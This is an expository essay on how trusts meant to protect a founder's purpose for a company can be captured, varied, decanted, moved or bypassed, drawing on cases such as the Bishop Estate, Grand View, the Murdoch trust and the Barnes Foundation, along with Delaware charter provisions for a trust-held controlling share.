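Whoever appoints a trustee can choose someone who already agrees with them. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, measured the share of a company's directors who had joined after its chief executive took office. As that share rose, chief executives became less likely to lose their jobs over poor results, and their pay rose. The count of independent directors who had arrived before the chief executive was a better guide to how well a board monitored than the usual count of all independent directors. A founder may likewise pick trustees who have no business or family ties to her but who she expects will agree with her.

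Trustees have more reason to keep agreeing with someone who can renew their appointment or dismiss them, especially if their fee is large. The Wylys' protectors could replace the trustees, who always complied, according to Bessemer Trust's *SEC vs. Wyly Case Summary* (2014). Even an unused veto can influence trustees, because they may stop proposing what they expect the protector to refuse.

Influence through shared friends and careers is harder to detect. A trustee who hopes for a seat on another board, or who will meet the founder at dinner next week, has something to lose by opposing her even if she has no formal power over him.

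Trustees also depend on the people who supply their information. In *Dawson-Damer*, a Bahamian case that reached the Privy Council in 2025, the trustee company Grampian managed a family trust whose possible beneficiaries included Ashley Dawson-Damer, a widow. In 2006 and 2009 Grampian moved about 98 per cent of the assets, worth $402 million, into new trusts that excluded her. Nobody consulted her, and she found out in 2013.

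Burrows and Rose (2025), in *Ashley Dawson-Damer v Grampian Trust Company Ltd and another (The Bahamas)*, recount the trial judge's findings. Grampian relied on "Family Advisers", some of whom were hostile to Dawson-Damer. Their information about her was old and came partly from newspapers. In 2006 a senior barrister had advised that Grampian needed enough information to consider every beneficiary's claims, but apparently neither the advisers who attended the meeting nor the solicitor passed this on.

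The judge held that Grampian had fallen short of what a prudent trustee would do, but let the transfers stand. He thought its directors had acted in good faith and was not satisfied that better information would have changed their decision. The Privy Council dismissed her appeal. *James MacDougald writes about trustees' duties in Trusts & Trustees* (Ten Old Square, 2025), which comes from the chambers of one of Grampian's barristers, explains that a court will intervene only if the trustees' deliberations were bad enough to breach their fiduciary duty. Advisers can therefore slant a decision without making it easy to overturn.

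### Letters of wishes

A settlor can also write the trustees a letter of wishes, a non-binding request to take certain things into account when they use their powers. The founder might say she hopes they will keep the present chief executive and never sell to a competitor.

The leading English discussion of letters of wishes is by Briggs (2008), in *Breakspear & Ors v Ackland & Anor*. He thought few people would argue that trustees could treat a settlor's clear and rational wishes as irrelevant. But trustees must still decide for themselves, and a Jersey court he discusses called such a letter "an informal document which the trustees are free to ignore".

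Briggs held that the trustees of a family trust generally need not show the settlor's letter of wishes to a beneficiary who asks, unless they think disclosure would serve the trust. They also need not give reasons for refusing. He relied on a rule from 1851 that protects trustees from having to explain discretionary decisions. Confidentiality lets a settlor warn the trustees about a son's gambling without humiliating him, and it discourages lawsuits over every payment. Kirby, an Australian judge, had argued that the letter is a companion to the trust document, so beneficiaries should see both.

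Kirby's view is more persuasive for a trust that controls a company, because the trustees have no family quarrel to prevent and a secret letter could contain the instructions they follow in practice. Briggs left open how his rule applies to business trusts. He also doubted that a settlor could forbid trustees to disclose her letter.

A settlor might keep sending new letters as her views change. In the *Grand View* case about the Formosa Plastics fortune, the Privy Council would consider only a letter written at the same time as the trust document, according to DQ's *Case Law Update Trustee Decision Making* (2023). If later letters counted, they could gradually give the trust a new purpose. This restriction limits what trustees can cite in court, but they can still read any letters or emails the settlor sends later.

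A settlor's wishes can matter a great deal even without a letter of wishes. The settlor in *Dawson-Damer* was a company that had left no such letter. The trial judge concluded from witnesses and old documents that in 1992 its directors had meant the money mainly for later generations. Pollard (2025) quotes the Privy Council's view that, given this intention, Dawson-Damer could not show that a proper decision even "might have been" different.

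### Five trustees who choose their successors

Suppose a trust has five trustees, who fill vacancies by majority vote. Three of them do what the founder wants, and two resist.

Suppose three of a trust's five trustees side with an outsider, two oppose her, and the board elects trustees by majority vote. If all five serve one-year terms, the three can replace both dissenters within a year. If they serve five-year terms, one of which ends each year, the three must wait for the dissenters' terms to run out. This takes two years if those terms are the next to end and five years if one of the dissenters has just started a term.

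Now suppose the founder has no allies on the board. With one-year terms, she could gain three seats at a single election if she persuaded a majority of the current trustees to vote for her candidates. With staggered five-year terms, she would need to win three vacancies in a row, which would take about three years. The trustees could see how the first newcomer voted before choosing the next.

Staggered terms protect a board against sudden capture, but they also help a captured majority keep control. On a board of five, three captured trustees can fill each vacancy, including their own, with people like themselves, and the honest minority cannot stop them. But if departing trustees may not vote on their successors, the minority can block the choice of a captured trustee's replacement, because the other four split two against two. One-year terms let a sound majority quickly drop a colleague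 who has come under the founder's influence, but every trustee must please the majority each year to stay. Anthropic chose one-year terms when it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, with the trustees electing their successors.

### The Bishop Estate

Bernice Pauahi Bishop, a Hawaiian princess, left roughly a tenth of the kingdom's land to a charitable trust for what became the Kamehameha Schools. By 1998 the trust was worth about $10 billion, according to *Overview of the Bishop Estate Controversy* (1998). Under her will, the justices of Hawaii's Supreme Court filled vacancies among the five trustees. This arrangement looks like a good safeguard, since the justices were used to deciding impartially and had no share in the trust's money.

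By the 1990s the politicians who helped choose the justices were becoming trustees themselves. The governor, the chief justice and the leaders of both houses of the legislature chose members of the commission that nominated justices. The trustees of those years included a former chief justice, a former leader of each house and a former chairman of the commission.

*Broken Trust*, a 1997 newspaper essay by King, Kekumano and colleagues, describes how the justices filled a vacancy in 1994. They asked a panel of community leaders for a list of candidates, and the panel left out the governor, John Waihee, who had appointed all the justices. When Gladys Brandt, the panel's chair and a co-author of the essay, delivered the list, one justice asked, "Where's his name?" The justices rejected the list and chose Gerard Jervis, a friend of Waihee's. Brandt and her co-authors were campaigning for reform,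 but she witnessed the meeting herself.

The trustees each paid themselves about $900,000 a year on average. The will had no provision for pay, and they relied on a vague formula in state law. Trustees of comparable private foundations generally received less than $100,000, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *For Trustees Who Run Hawaii's Bishop Estate, the Rewards Are Influence*. The trustees also spent about $1 million of the trust's money lobbying against a federal law on excessive pay at charities, and that money went to a law firm that Waihee had joined after leaving office.

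The court's investigator found that the trustees had quietly moved $350 million of income into the trust's capital when they should have spent it on the schools. Over three years the trust's investments returned minus 1 per cent. The investigator compared getting information from the trustees to getting it from the CIA. A separate fact-finder reported that Lokelani Lindsey, the trustee in charge of education, had bullied staff and undermined the schools' president. Staff had orders to admit favoured applicants, whose files carried a red dot. One request to admit an applicant this way reportedly came from a justice who had pushed for Lindsey's appointment.

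Much of this was plain breach of duty, but capture helps explain why it lasted so long. The justices had chosen the trustees they might have to judge. The attorney general was a political appointee, and no attorney general had ever gone to court to remove a trustee.

*Broken Trust* changed this. The attorney general, Margery Bronster, began an investigation, and in December 1997 four of the five justices gave up appointing trustees (Matsubara, 1999, *Master's Report on the Petition for the Establishment of a Procedure*). In 1998 Bronster asked the probate court to remove all five trustees, but the trial was unlikely to start before 2000. Meanwhile, two trustees sued to remove Lindsey, and a judge dismissed her permanently on 6 May 1999. Daysog (1999) reported that no trustee had lost the job this way before.

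The next day the probate judge temporarily removed four trustees, including Lindsey, and accepted the fifth's resignation. The federal tax authority had threatened to revoke the trust's tax exemption unless they left, according to *Scandal-Beset Hawaiian Charity's Trustees Exit* (Los Angeles Times). The authority also demanded a better way of choosing trustees, according to *Trustees Ousted in Hawaii* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy). The state's institutions had moved slowly until an outside body with leverage over the trust's money intervened. Ten years after the essay, *Making it all pono a work in progress* (King, 2007) still listed trustee selection among the trust's main controversies.

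### Evidence from self-electing boards

Denmark's foundation-owned companies show that a board can choose its own members without ending up like Hawaii's trustees. Hansmann and Thomsen studied 110 of these companies from 2003 to 2008 in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2018). Most of the foundations' boards elected their own members, who had no financial stake in the company, yet foundation-owned companies have been roughly as profitable as others.

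Hansmann and Thomsen compared foundations with one another. If no more than two members of the foundation's board also sat on the company's board, the company earned 6.4 per cent a year on its assets, compared with 3.8 per cent if three or more did. Returns were highest when a few people, up to a quarter of the foundation's board, sat on both. Companies with no overlap did worse than average, perhaps because their foundations knew too little about them. At 39 per cent of the companies, the overlap was complete, so the board was supervising itself. (OpenAI's nonprofit and its business have also had largely the same directors.)

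The researchers also scored each foundation on six features, including board separation, a separate office and outside shareholders. Each extra point was associated with a return about 1.1 percentage points higher. Profitable companies may find it easier to attract outside shareholders and pay for separate offices, so the researchers scored 84 of the foundations as they were in 1998. Those scores predicted later profits, but 1998 profits did not predict later scores.

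This makes it more likely that governance affects profits, but does not prove it. Few foundations changed their structure during the study, and when the researchers looked only at changes within each company, the effect was no longer significant. They also measured profit, which is a poor test of loyalty to a purpose because a captured board could abandon the founder's mission and still run a profitable company.

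### What the remedies cost

An outside body can appoint trustees so that neither the founder nor the current board controls the succession. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled the brewery since 1882. Hawaii's justices also appointed trustees from outside, but those trustees received nearly $1 million a year, which made the posts worth competing for. The directors in Hansmann and Thomsen's study received about $13,000 a year on average. Modest pay makes a post less attractive as a political reward, but it favours people who are rich or retired. Several appointing bodies would be harder to capture than one, though each might appoint people who put that body's interests first.

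Trustees also need money and staff that the founder and the company cannot take away. Grampian might have heard Dawson-Damer's side if it had employed someone to check what the advisers said. An endowment could pay for such staff, but the founder would have to provide it at the start. The Danish results suggest that some contact with the company is still useful.

The trust document could require trustees to publish any letter of wishes and a record of the founder's later requests. Outsiders could then see how often the trustees agreed with her, although the trustees could easily leave private conversations out of the record. The founder would also be less frank, and some business matters would have to stay secret.

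King and colleagues proposed fixed terms with no expectation of reappointment. A single term of five or more years would be better than a series of one-year terms, because a trustee who cannot be re-elected has no need to please the people who vote on renewals. A trustee may still want a job from the founder afterwards, so the trust document should bar her from taking one for some years. The drawback of single terms is that the trust loses experienced trustees when their terms end and may have to keep a poor one for the full term.

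## Changing or ending an irrevocable trust

A founder who has no control over the trustees may still be able to change the terms they work under. A variation is a change to a trust's terms after its creation, and the word "irrevocable" does little to prevent one. In the family trust behind the *Grand View* case, clause 23 read "This Declaration shall be irrevocable", while clause 10 let the trustees amend every other provision. An irrevocability clause stops the settlor from cancelling the trust alone, but beneficiaries, trustees and judges may still be able to change or end it.

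### When every beneficiary agrees

Under the rule from the English case *Saunders v Vautier*, beneficiaries can end a trust, even if the settlor or trustees object, provided they are all adults of sound mind and together own the whole interest in the property. Richard Wright had left £2,000 of East India stock on trust for his great-nephew, Daniel Vautier. The trustees were to reinvest the dividends until Vautier turned 25 and then hand everything over. In 1841, aged 21, Vautier asked for it immediately. The court agreed because nobody else had a right to the stock and an adult may do as he likes with his own property. Later judges extended the rule to groups of beneficiaries.

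Suppose the founder puts the shares carrying her 60 votes in an English trust for her two adult children. She cannot revoke the trust, but she can ask her children to end it by demanding the shares, which they could then give back to her.

American courts are stricter. Wilbur Claflin's will left his son $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. The son, who was the only beneficiary, sued for all of it before he turned 25. In *Claflin v Claflin* (1889), the Massachusetts court refused because the father was entitled to make his son wait and nothing had happened to defeat his plan. The Illinois Compiled Statutes' *Modification or termination of noncharitable irrevocable trust by consent* lets beneficiaries who all agree end a trust only if a court finds that continuing it isn't necessary to achieve any material purpose.

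This limit protects the settlor's plan, so in many states she can waive it. The West Virginia Code's *Modification or termination of noncharitable irrevocable trust by consent* requires the court to approve a change if the settlor and all the beneficiaries consent, even if the change is inconsistent with a material purpose of the trust, so the judge has little to decide except whether they really consented.

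After the settlor dies, a court may hold the family to the settlor's plan. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2015) considered a trust created by the will of Wallace Flint, who had expected the trustee to manage the investments. The beneficiary who received the income asked to limit the trustee to an administrative role, and the court refused because Flint's intent controlled.

A purpose trust has nobody who could use the rule in *Saunders v Vautier*, since no group of people owns the whole interest.

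### Children and the unborn

Unanimous consent is often impossible because some beneficiaries are children or have not been born. England's Variation of Trusts Act 1958 lets a court consent for them, and for people who lack mental capacity or might become beneficiaries later. Capable adults with existing interests must still decide for themselves. The court normally has to find that the change benefits the people it consents for.

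The settlor's wishes carry little weight. In *Goulding v James* (1997), a woman's will gave her daughter only the income from her estate and made her grandson wait for the capital until he was 40. They proposed to take 45 per cent each immediately and leave 10 per cent for great-grandchildren not yet born. The first judge refused because the woman had wanted the opposite. The Court of Appeal allowed it because the unborn great-grandchildren would be better off and the adults could do as they pleased with their own interests.

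The court can approve variations of a trust, but judges have disagreed about when a change goes so far that it creates a new trust. In *Grand View*, the Privy Council recounts a 1964 decision that the court could not approve a complete resettlement of the property. Four years later, Mr Justice Megarry approved an arrangement that kept only the "general drift" of the old trust. He thought it was enough for the underlying purpose to survive, even if the means were wholly different.

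American statutes often let a relative represent a child instead. Under the Delaware Code's *Trusts*, a person with a substantially identical interest can bind a child or an unborn beneficiary if the two have no material conflict of interest. The Vermont Statutes' *Modification or termination of noncharitable irrevocable trust by consent* lets a court approve a change even when a beneficiary objects, if that beneficiary's interests are adequately protected and the court could have approved the change had everyone agreed.

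None of these rules lets anyone consent on behalf of a purpose. The 1958 Act lets a court consent for people who cannot do so themselves, but a purpose trust has no such people.

### Changes under the Uniform Trust Code

The Uniform Trust Code, the American model statute, lists the grounds for changing a trust in sections 410 to 417. Section 410 sets out who may apply to the court and provides that a trust ends when it has no purpose left to achieve or its purposes become unlawful or impossible. The other sections work as follows, though states have altered the details.

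| Section | Who must agree or act | What the court asks | Non-charitable purpose trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 411: consent | All beneficiaries, with or without the settlor | Did they consent? If the settlor did not, would the change defeat a material purpose? | Doubtful, because it has no beneficiaries |
| 412: unforeseen circumstances | A trustee or beneficiary applies | Would a change further the trust's purposes in circumstances the settlor did not anticipate? | Yes |
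| 413: cy-près | A trustee applies, or the settlor of a charitable trust | Has the charitable purpose become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful? | No |
| 414: small trusts | The trustee, after giving notice, or a court | Is the trust worth too little to justify its running costs? | Yes |
| 415: mistakes | A trustee or beneficiary applies | Is there clear and convincing evidence that a mistake affected the terms? | Yes |
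| 416: tax | A trustee or beneficiary applies | Would the change serve the settlor's tax aims without contradicting her probable intention? | Yes, but rarely useful |
| 417: combining or dividing trusts | The trustee, after giving notice | If someone objects, would it harm anyone's rights or the trust's purposes? | Yes |

Section 412 matters most for a trust that controls a company, because a judge can use it without anyone's consent. For example, the trustees might argue that the company will fail unless a competitor buys it, and that the founder didn't foresee this when she told them to keep it independent. The judge must follow her probable intention as far as practicable, but she may be dead, and the trustees may be the only witnesses to what she intended.

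Under Section 414 of the model text, a trustee can end a trust worth less than $50,000 without going to court if it isn't worth the cost of running. This could let a trustee end a trust that controls a huge company, because a special class of shares may carry the controlling votes but have almost no market value. If those shares are all the trust owns, the trust document should exclude this section.

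### Delaware's agreements out of court

Delaware lets people make many of these changes without a judge. Under the Delaware Code's *Nonjudicial settlement agreements* (2025), everyone whose interest would be affected can sign a binding agreement about almost any matter involving a trust. The signers may include the trustees, the beneficiaries, the living settlor and anyone with a power to appoint trustees. They can replace a trustee, give the trustees new powers or move the trust elsewhere. The agreement can't violate a material purpose of the trust unless the settlor is a party to it. A court considers the agreement only if someone brings a case about it.

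The other procedure, in which a living settlor rewrites the trust with the consent of the beneficiaries and officeholders, has become easier to exclude. The 2019 Delaware Code allowed it even if the trust document prohibited amendment. The current version lets the document expressly exclude the procedure, but stating only that the trust "is irrevocable and may not be amended" probably does not exclude it.

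An independent trustee is a safeguard here because the statute imposes no duty to consent, and he is not liable for refusing unless he commits wilful misconduct. The protection therefore depends on how independent the trustee is from the settlor.

For a purpose trust, the two procedures have different limits. The Delaware Code allows a change of purpose only by the living settlor's procedure or by a court, whatever other statutes provide. The section on settlement agreements seems to let a settlor and the other parties change the purpose too, but the stricter rule probably prevails. They could still use a settlement agreement to change who the trustees are, which may be all the founder needs. (A trust document can also create its own way to amend it, as Anthropic did when it gave a supermajority of shareholders that power over its Long-Term Benefit Trust.)

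### The Murdoch family trust

Rupert Murdoch's family trust holds large blocks of voting shares in Fox, which owns Fox News, and News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*. Beyer (2024), in *Professor Explains Legal Background Behind Murdoch Trust Dispute*, traces the trust to Murdoch's divorce from his second wife. The trust was irrevocable, and after Murdoch's death his four eldest children, Prudence, Elisabeth, Lachlan and James, were to have equal votes.

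Murdoch later wanted to give sole control to Lachlan, who ran both companies and shared his conservative politics. The other three could outvote Lachlan after their father died. The proposed change would have taken away their votes but not their share of the money, according to Fortune (2024). Murdoch argued that they would all be richer with Lachlan in charge, because the companies would keep their editorial direction.

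The trust's terms reportedly allowed Murdoch to change it if he acted in good faith and solely for his heirs' benefit, so the case depended on why he wanted the change. Murdoch and the four children gave evidence in private in Nevada in September 2024. In December, probate commissioner Edmund Gorman ruled against Murdoch. The ruling was sealed, but The New York Times obtained it. According to the Associated Press' *Probate commissioner rejects Rupert Murdoch's attempt to change family trust* (2024), Gorman found that Murdoch and Lachlan had acted in "bad faith". He called the plan a "carefully crafted charade" to make Lachlan's position permanent, whatever the effect on the companies or the other beneficiaries.

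Murdoch's lawyer planned to appeal, but the family settled in September 2025. Prudence, Elisabeth and James gave up their interests for about $1.1 billion each. New trusts for Lachlan and his younger half-sisters, Grace and Chloe, took over the family's remaining shares, and Lachlan received control until 2050.

Murdoch therefore got most of what the commissioner had refused him, less than a year later and with his children's agreement. The trust had still protected the three of them, because their father could not take their votes without their consent, but it did not protect the equal division of power. To guarantee that division for good, he would have needed an arrangement that did not rely on people who could sell their rights. In a purpose trust, no child would have had an interest to sell, but the three might also have had no standing to stop him.

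### Decanting

A trustee who decants a trust moves its property into a new trust with different terms. The leading example is the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Morse v. Kraft* (2013). In 1982 Robert Kraft, who later bought the New England Patriots football team, and his wife Myra created an irrevocable trust for their four young sons. Richard Morse was the only trustee, and the terms barred the sons from deciding how much money they received. Thirty years later, when Morse was 81 and the sons were in their forties, he wanted to move the property into a new trust that would let them make those decisions.

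The move would have tax advantages only if Morse could make it without permission from a beneficiary or a court, so he asked the judges to confirm that he could. They did. The trust's terms gave him almost unlimited discretion to pay money to each son or use it for that son's benefit. The court reasoned that a trustee with the power to give a beneficiary money outright usually also has the lesser power to put it in another trust for him. Kraft, Morse and the lawyer who drafted the trust also swore that they had intended in 1982 to allow such transfers.

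The court refused to hold that every trustee has this power. The trust's terms determine whether a trustee has it, and a trustee who does must act in the beneficiaries' interests. The judges did not decide whether Morse's plan met that test. Decanting can still disadvantage a beneficiary who has not agreed to it. In *Ferri v. Powell-Ferri* (2017), the same court upheld a transfer that trustees had made without telling the beneficiary, Paul Ferri. The transfer ended his right to withdraw most of the money, which kept that money out of his wife's reach in their divorce.

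Many states now have decanting statutes, which let a trustee move assets from one trust into another. Delaware's statute, as published by Counsel Stack, requires the trustee to have authority to pay income or capital to "proper objects", the people eligible for payments under the trust. The trust document can rule out decanting. In one Delaware case, Fox Rothschild explains, a trustee transferred assets without a present power to distribute the capital. The judge called the transfer a "null act" and treated the assets as though they had never left the old trust.

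A trust that holds shares only to vote them for a purpose would probably fail the same test, because its trustees have nobody to pay. They could still transfer the shares if the trust document separately allowed them to move assets to another trust. A founder who fears decanting should therefore look for such powers as well as for the word "decanting".

### Grand View and the improper use of a power

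The brothers YC and YT Wang, who built the Formosa Plastics Group, arranged two trusts in Bermuda on 10 May 2001. One was a purpose trust, meant to support the company and serve society. The other was a family trust for their children and later descendants, and it owned a company whose Formosa shares were worth about $90 million. Clause 8 of the family trust let the trustee add or exclude "any person or class or description of persons" as a beneficiary. Another clause made the trustee's discretion "absolute and unfettered".

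By 2005 the brothers had decided to keep large personal shareholdings, which their children would inherit, and they no longer saw any need for a family trust. Four of the trustee's five directors were the brothers' children, and the fifth was a long-standing colleague. That September the directors added the trustee of the purpose trust as a beneficiary, excluded every family member, and gave all the assets to the purpose trust. They did not ask a court for guidance first, though they could have.

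Winston Wong, YC Wang's eldest son, sued in 2018. The trustee of the purpose trust argued that clause 8 allowed anything its wording covered and that the directors had done what the founders wanted. The Privy Council accepted that the wording covered the transfer, but it also considered the purpose of the power. Under the proper-purpose rule, a trustee may use a fiduciary power only for the purposes for which the settlor gave it. The rule applies even to a trustee who acts in good faith.

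The judges looked for those purposes in the trust document and the circumstances of May 2001. During the trust's 100 years, only the founders' descendants and anyone the trustee added could receive money, and whatever remained at the end went to descendants. The founders had also created a purpose trust on the same day, which suggested that they meant to keep the two funds separate. Clause 8 was therefore meant to help the family. The trustee could properly have used it to add, for example, a widow, a stepchild or a charity that a family member felt morally obliged to support. Using it to cut off the whole family was improper, so the transfer was void.

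The founders' later wishes could not make this use of the power valid, because a settlor cannot use later wishes to give a power a new purpose. The case is therefore strong authority against a founder who regrets the terms she chose and persuades friendly trustees to reinterpret them.

Its protection still depends on the drafting. The judges rejected Wong's argument for an absolute rule that no power can ever destroy the foundation of a trust. They cited an Australian decision that modern family trusts often allow fundamental changes. If a founder writes a clause that expressly lets the trustees replace one purpose with another, a court might well uphold its use.

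Without such a clause, the judges thought there was "no doubt a strong presumption" against using a power of amendment to alter a trust's purpose. This should help a purpose trust if someone has standing to rely on it. The challenge would also need to be decided quickly. The ruling came 17 years after the transfer, and the shares had already risen to about $560 million by the time of the earlier appeal in Bermuda. A court can return shares after that long, but it could hardly undo what a company's directors had done in the meantime.

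### Moving the trust

Trustees can sometimes get easier rules by moving the trust to another jurisdiction. Many trust documents let them do this without anyone else's agreement, as clause 21 of the Wangs' family trust did. Trustees without this power may need a court's approval. In *Re Weston's Settlements* (1969), the English Court of Appeal refused to let a family move its trusts to Jersey. The family had lived there only a short time and had moved mainly to avoid tax. Lord Denning thought the court had to consider the children's whole upbringing, and he doubted that moving countries for tax reasons was good for them.

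Delaware makes it simple to move a trust there. Under the Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions*, a trust is administered in the state if, for example, its only trustee is a company with a trust office there. Delaware law then governs the trust's administration, even if the trust document has a general clause choosing another state's law. To prevent this, the document must expressly choose the other state's law and say that this law will continue to apply if the place of administration changes.

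Suppose the founder's trust is in another state, and she has kept only the power to replace its trustees. She replaces all three with a Delaware trust company. The trust is now administered in Delaware, and the procedure for a living settlor becomes available. Under another rule that now applies, a power to replace a trustee includes a power to add trustees and give one of them exclusive responsibility for particular decisions. The founder could add a friend as trustee and give him alone the power to vote the 60 shares. The trust company would get 30 days' notice but would not have to consent.

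A court might object to moving the trust to Delaware for an improper purpose. It might also hold that the old state's law still decides what the beneficiaries own, since Delaware applies its own law only to the trust's administration. Moving the trust doesn't by itself extend its duration. But someone has to raise these objections, and a purpose trust is as easy to move as any other if the new jurisdiction recognises such trusts. The founder can prevent such a move by fixing the governing law in the trust document and giving up the power to choose trustees.

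### Cy-près and the Barnes Foundation

Cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible", is a court's power to redirect a charitable gift to a similar purpose when the original one fails. If someone leaves money to fight a disease that no longer exists, a judge can give it to research on a related disease. Without cy-près, the settlor's heirs would often have a claim to the money. A related rule, deviation, lets a court keep the purpose and change the instructions for achieving it. Which rule applies depends on what the judge thinks the purpose is, as the fate of Albert Barnes's paintings shows.

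Barnes made a fortune from an antiseptic and spent much of it on works by Renoir, Cézanne and Matisse. In 1922 he created a foundation in Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia, to teach people how to look at art. He disliked the city's art establishment and gave detailed instructions to keep his collection out of its control. After he and his wife died, the foundation could not move, lend or sell the pictures. Lincoln University, a historically Black institution, would eventually nominate four of the five trustees.

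By the late 1990s the foundation was running out of money. Barnes had restricted how it could invest, neighbours objected to more visitors, and the trustees had spent heavily on lawsuits. In 2002 they asked a Pennsylvania court for permission to move the gallery to central Philadelphia and enlarge the board to 15. Three large charitable foundations had offered to help raise $150 million if the court agreed to both.

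Judge Stanley Ott approved the larger board in January 2004 and the move that December. He treated the Merion building as a means of teaching art, which made this a case of deviation more than of strict cy-près. He also concluded that the foundation could not survive by selling land and works that were not on the gallery's walls. The attorney general, who was supposed to protect the charity's purpose, backed the plan, and Ott criticised the office for not testing it. The new gallery opened in 2012 with the pictures arranged almost as before.

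Ott's reasoning is defensible, because a bankrupt foundation could not teach anyone. But Barnes had cared a great deal about where the foundation was and who controlled it, and both changed. Lincoln went from nominating four of the five trustees to nominating five of 15. The donors had no legal power over the foundation, but they could make their money conditional on changing who controlled it. When opponents later tried to reopen the case, the court held that they had no standing.

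The same risk arises if a founder tells her trustees to keep a company independent so that it goes on making a medicine. A judge could decide that making the medicine is the purpose and independence is only a means. The Delaware Code extends the state's version of cy-près to non-charitable purpose trusts. The threshold is high, and financial trouble alone would probably not meet it. But the Code also preserves the courts' power to let trustees depart from instructions about keeping or selling property. The founder would do better to state that independence is itself a purpose, and to name who should receive the shares if the trust can no longer achieve it.

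## What a trust that holds only votes can control

Even if nobody can change a trust's terms, its trustees control only what the trust owns. Patagonia's trust owns only the company's few voting shares. A founder can give her trustees even less, a single share that pays no dividends and carries only the power to elect some of the directors. Anthropic's trust holds stock of this kind. Such trustees do not own the company's patents, buildings or cash, are not parties to its contracts, and do not employ its staff.

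### Four seats out of seven

A company's charter, which Delaware calls the certificate of incorporation, sets out what classes of shares the company can issue and what rights each class carries. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a charter can let one class elect one or more directors, and only that class can then remove them without cause.

Suppose the founder keeps the shares that carry her 60 votes. Her company adds a new class of shares, Class T, to its charter and issues the only Class T share to an independent trust. That share lets the trust elect four of the seven directors. The ordinary shareholders, who have 100 votes in all, elect the other three, and the founder's 60 votes let her choose all of them.

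The trustees have only indirect influence because the board manages the company. They can choose and replace directors, but those directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders and may not simply follow the trustees' orders. Most decisions need a majority of the directors present. If the trust's four directors vote together, they win 4–3. If one is absent, the vote ties at 3–3 and the proposal fails. If one sides with the founder's three directors, the founder wins 4–3. She therefore needs to win over only one director, whereas she needed two of the three trustees when the trust held her shares.

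| Decision | Who must agree | The trust's position |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring or dismissing the chief executive, setting budgets, signing ordinary contracts | Most of the board | Controls it while its four directors agree |
| Issuing shares that the charter already authorises | Most of the board | Controls it while its four directors agree |
| Merging, selling nearly all the assets, most charter amendments | Most of the board and most of the ordinary votes | Can block it through its directors but needs the founder's votes to pass it |
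| Amending the charter to take away Class T's right to elect four directors | Most of the board, most of the ordinary votes, and Class T | Can block it even if its directors change sides |
| Choosing the other three directors | Holders of the ordinary shares | Cannot reach it |
| Selling the founder's own shares | The founder | Cannot reach it |
| Staff resigning, or a lender demanding repayment | The staff or the lender | Cannot reach it |

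If a trust can block a decision only through the board, it loses that power as soon as one of the four directors changes sides. A class vote is safer because the trustees cast it themselves. Most of the clauses that protect a trust like this one therefore require Class T's consent for actions the board could otherwise take without it.

### Changing the charter

A Delaware corporation can amend its charter only if the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it. Section 242 of the Delaware Code also gives a class of shares its own vote on any amendment that would adversely change its "powers, preferences, or special rights". An amendment that cut the trust's board seats from four to two would therefore need the trustees' approval.

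The Delaware courts read this protection narrowly. Fox's Class A shares normally have no votes. In 2022 the company proposed a charter amendment to shield its officers from some shareholder lawsuits, and only the Class B shareholders voted on it. The Delaware Supreme Court held in 2024 that Class A shareholders had no right to a separate vote, because the right to sue officers was not a special right of that class.

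The founder could weaken the trust without changing the wording of its right to elect four directors. If the charter does not fix the number of directors, the bylaws do, and shareholders can normally change the bylaws without the board's approval. The founder could use her 60 votes to enlarge the board from seven seats to nine and fill the two new seats herself. The trust would still elect four directors, but they would no longer be a majority.

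The charter can prevent this by giving Class T a majority of the seats, however many there are. It should also require Class T's consent to any change in the board's powers or voting rules, since Delaware lets a charter give some directors more votes than others. Section 242 stops shareholders from removing a supermajority requirement by a smaller vote than the requirement sets, but the charter is safer if it states that Class T must also approve any change to its own protections.

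The trustees should also check the terms of the share. A charter can let the company buy back a share, or end the share's voting power when a particular event occurs.

### Issuing new shares

When the trust held the founder's 60 shares, 20 new votes were enough to end its majority. A Class T share avoids this problem because it elects four directors no matter how many ordinary shares exist.

New shares in the trust's own class are more dangerous. If the charter authorises 100 Class T shares and the company has issued only one, the board can issue the other 99 to the founder, who would then outvote the trust within the class. The Delaware Code also allows a charter to let the board create new series of shares and choose their voting powers. The charter should therefore authorise exactly one Class T share and bar the company from creating any other share with special rights to elect directors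 unless Class T consents. Section 242 normally gives a class a vote on increasing its number of authorised shares, but a charter can remove that vote, so the founder's lawyers should make sure this charter keeps it.

### Merging the company or moving it to another state

A merger can eliminate the Class T share without an ordinary charter amendment. The board approves a merger agreement, and the Delaware Code then requires holders of a majority of the voting shares to adopt it. The merger statute does not by itself require a separate vote by each class.

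Avatex, a struggling company, tried this in April 1998. It created a subsidiary called Xetava and announced the next day that Avatex would merge into it. Xetava would take the Avatex name, the preferred shareholders would receive ordinary shares, and the Avatex charter that protected them would disappear. That charter required the consent of two-thirds of one series of preferred shares for any harmful change to its provisions, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

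In *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court held that these words gave the series a vote on the merger. In an earlier case, preferred shareholders of Warner Communications had no vote on its merger with Time. Their terms also required a two-thirds vote for harmful changes, but that clause did not mention mergers.

A company can also leave Delaware. The board of Trade Desk, an advertising company, proposed converting it into a Nevada corporation. The conversion statute required only a majority of the votes, and the chief executive controlled about 49 per cent of them. The charter required two-thirds for amendments, but the Delaware Court of Chancery held in 2024 that this did not apply to the conversion. The founder's charter should therefore require Class T's consent to any merger, consolidation or conversion that would remove or weaken the class's rights.

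### Selling or licensing what matters

Under section 271 of the Delaware Code, shareholders must approve a sale, lease or exchange of "all or substantially all" of a company's assets. The board can sell anything less without their approval. Faegre Drinker's *The Corporate Guide* explains that, to decide whether a sale meets this threshold, courts ask whether the assets are vital to the company's operation, and whether selling them is out of the ordinary and substantially affects the company's existence and purpose.

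Suppose the company makes several medicines, and the founder created the trust to protect one that earns little money. The board could probably sell that medicine's patent without asking any shareholder. It could also license the patent exclusively to a competitor, so that the company still owned the patent but could no longer use it. Even if the deal were large enough to need a shareholder vote, the founder's 60 votes would be enough to approve it, and section 271 does not give Class T a separate vote.

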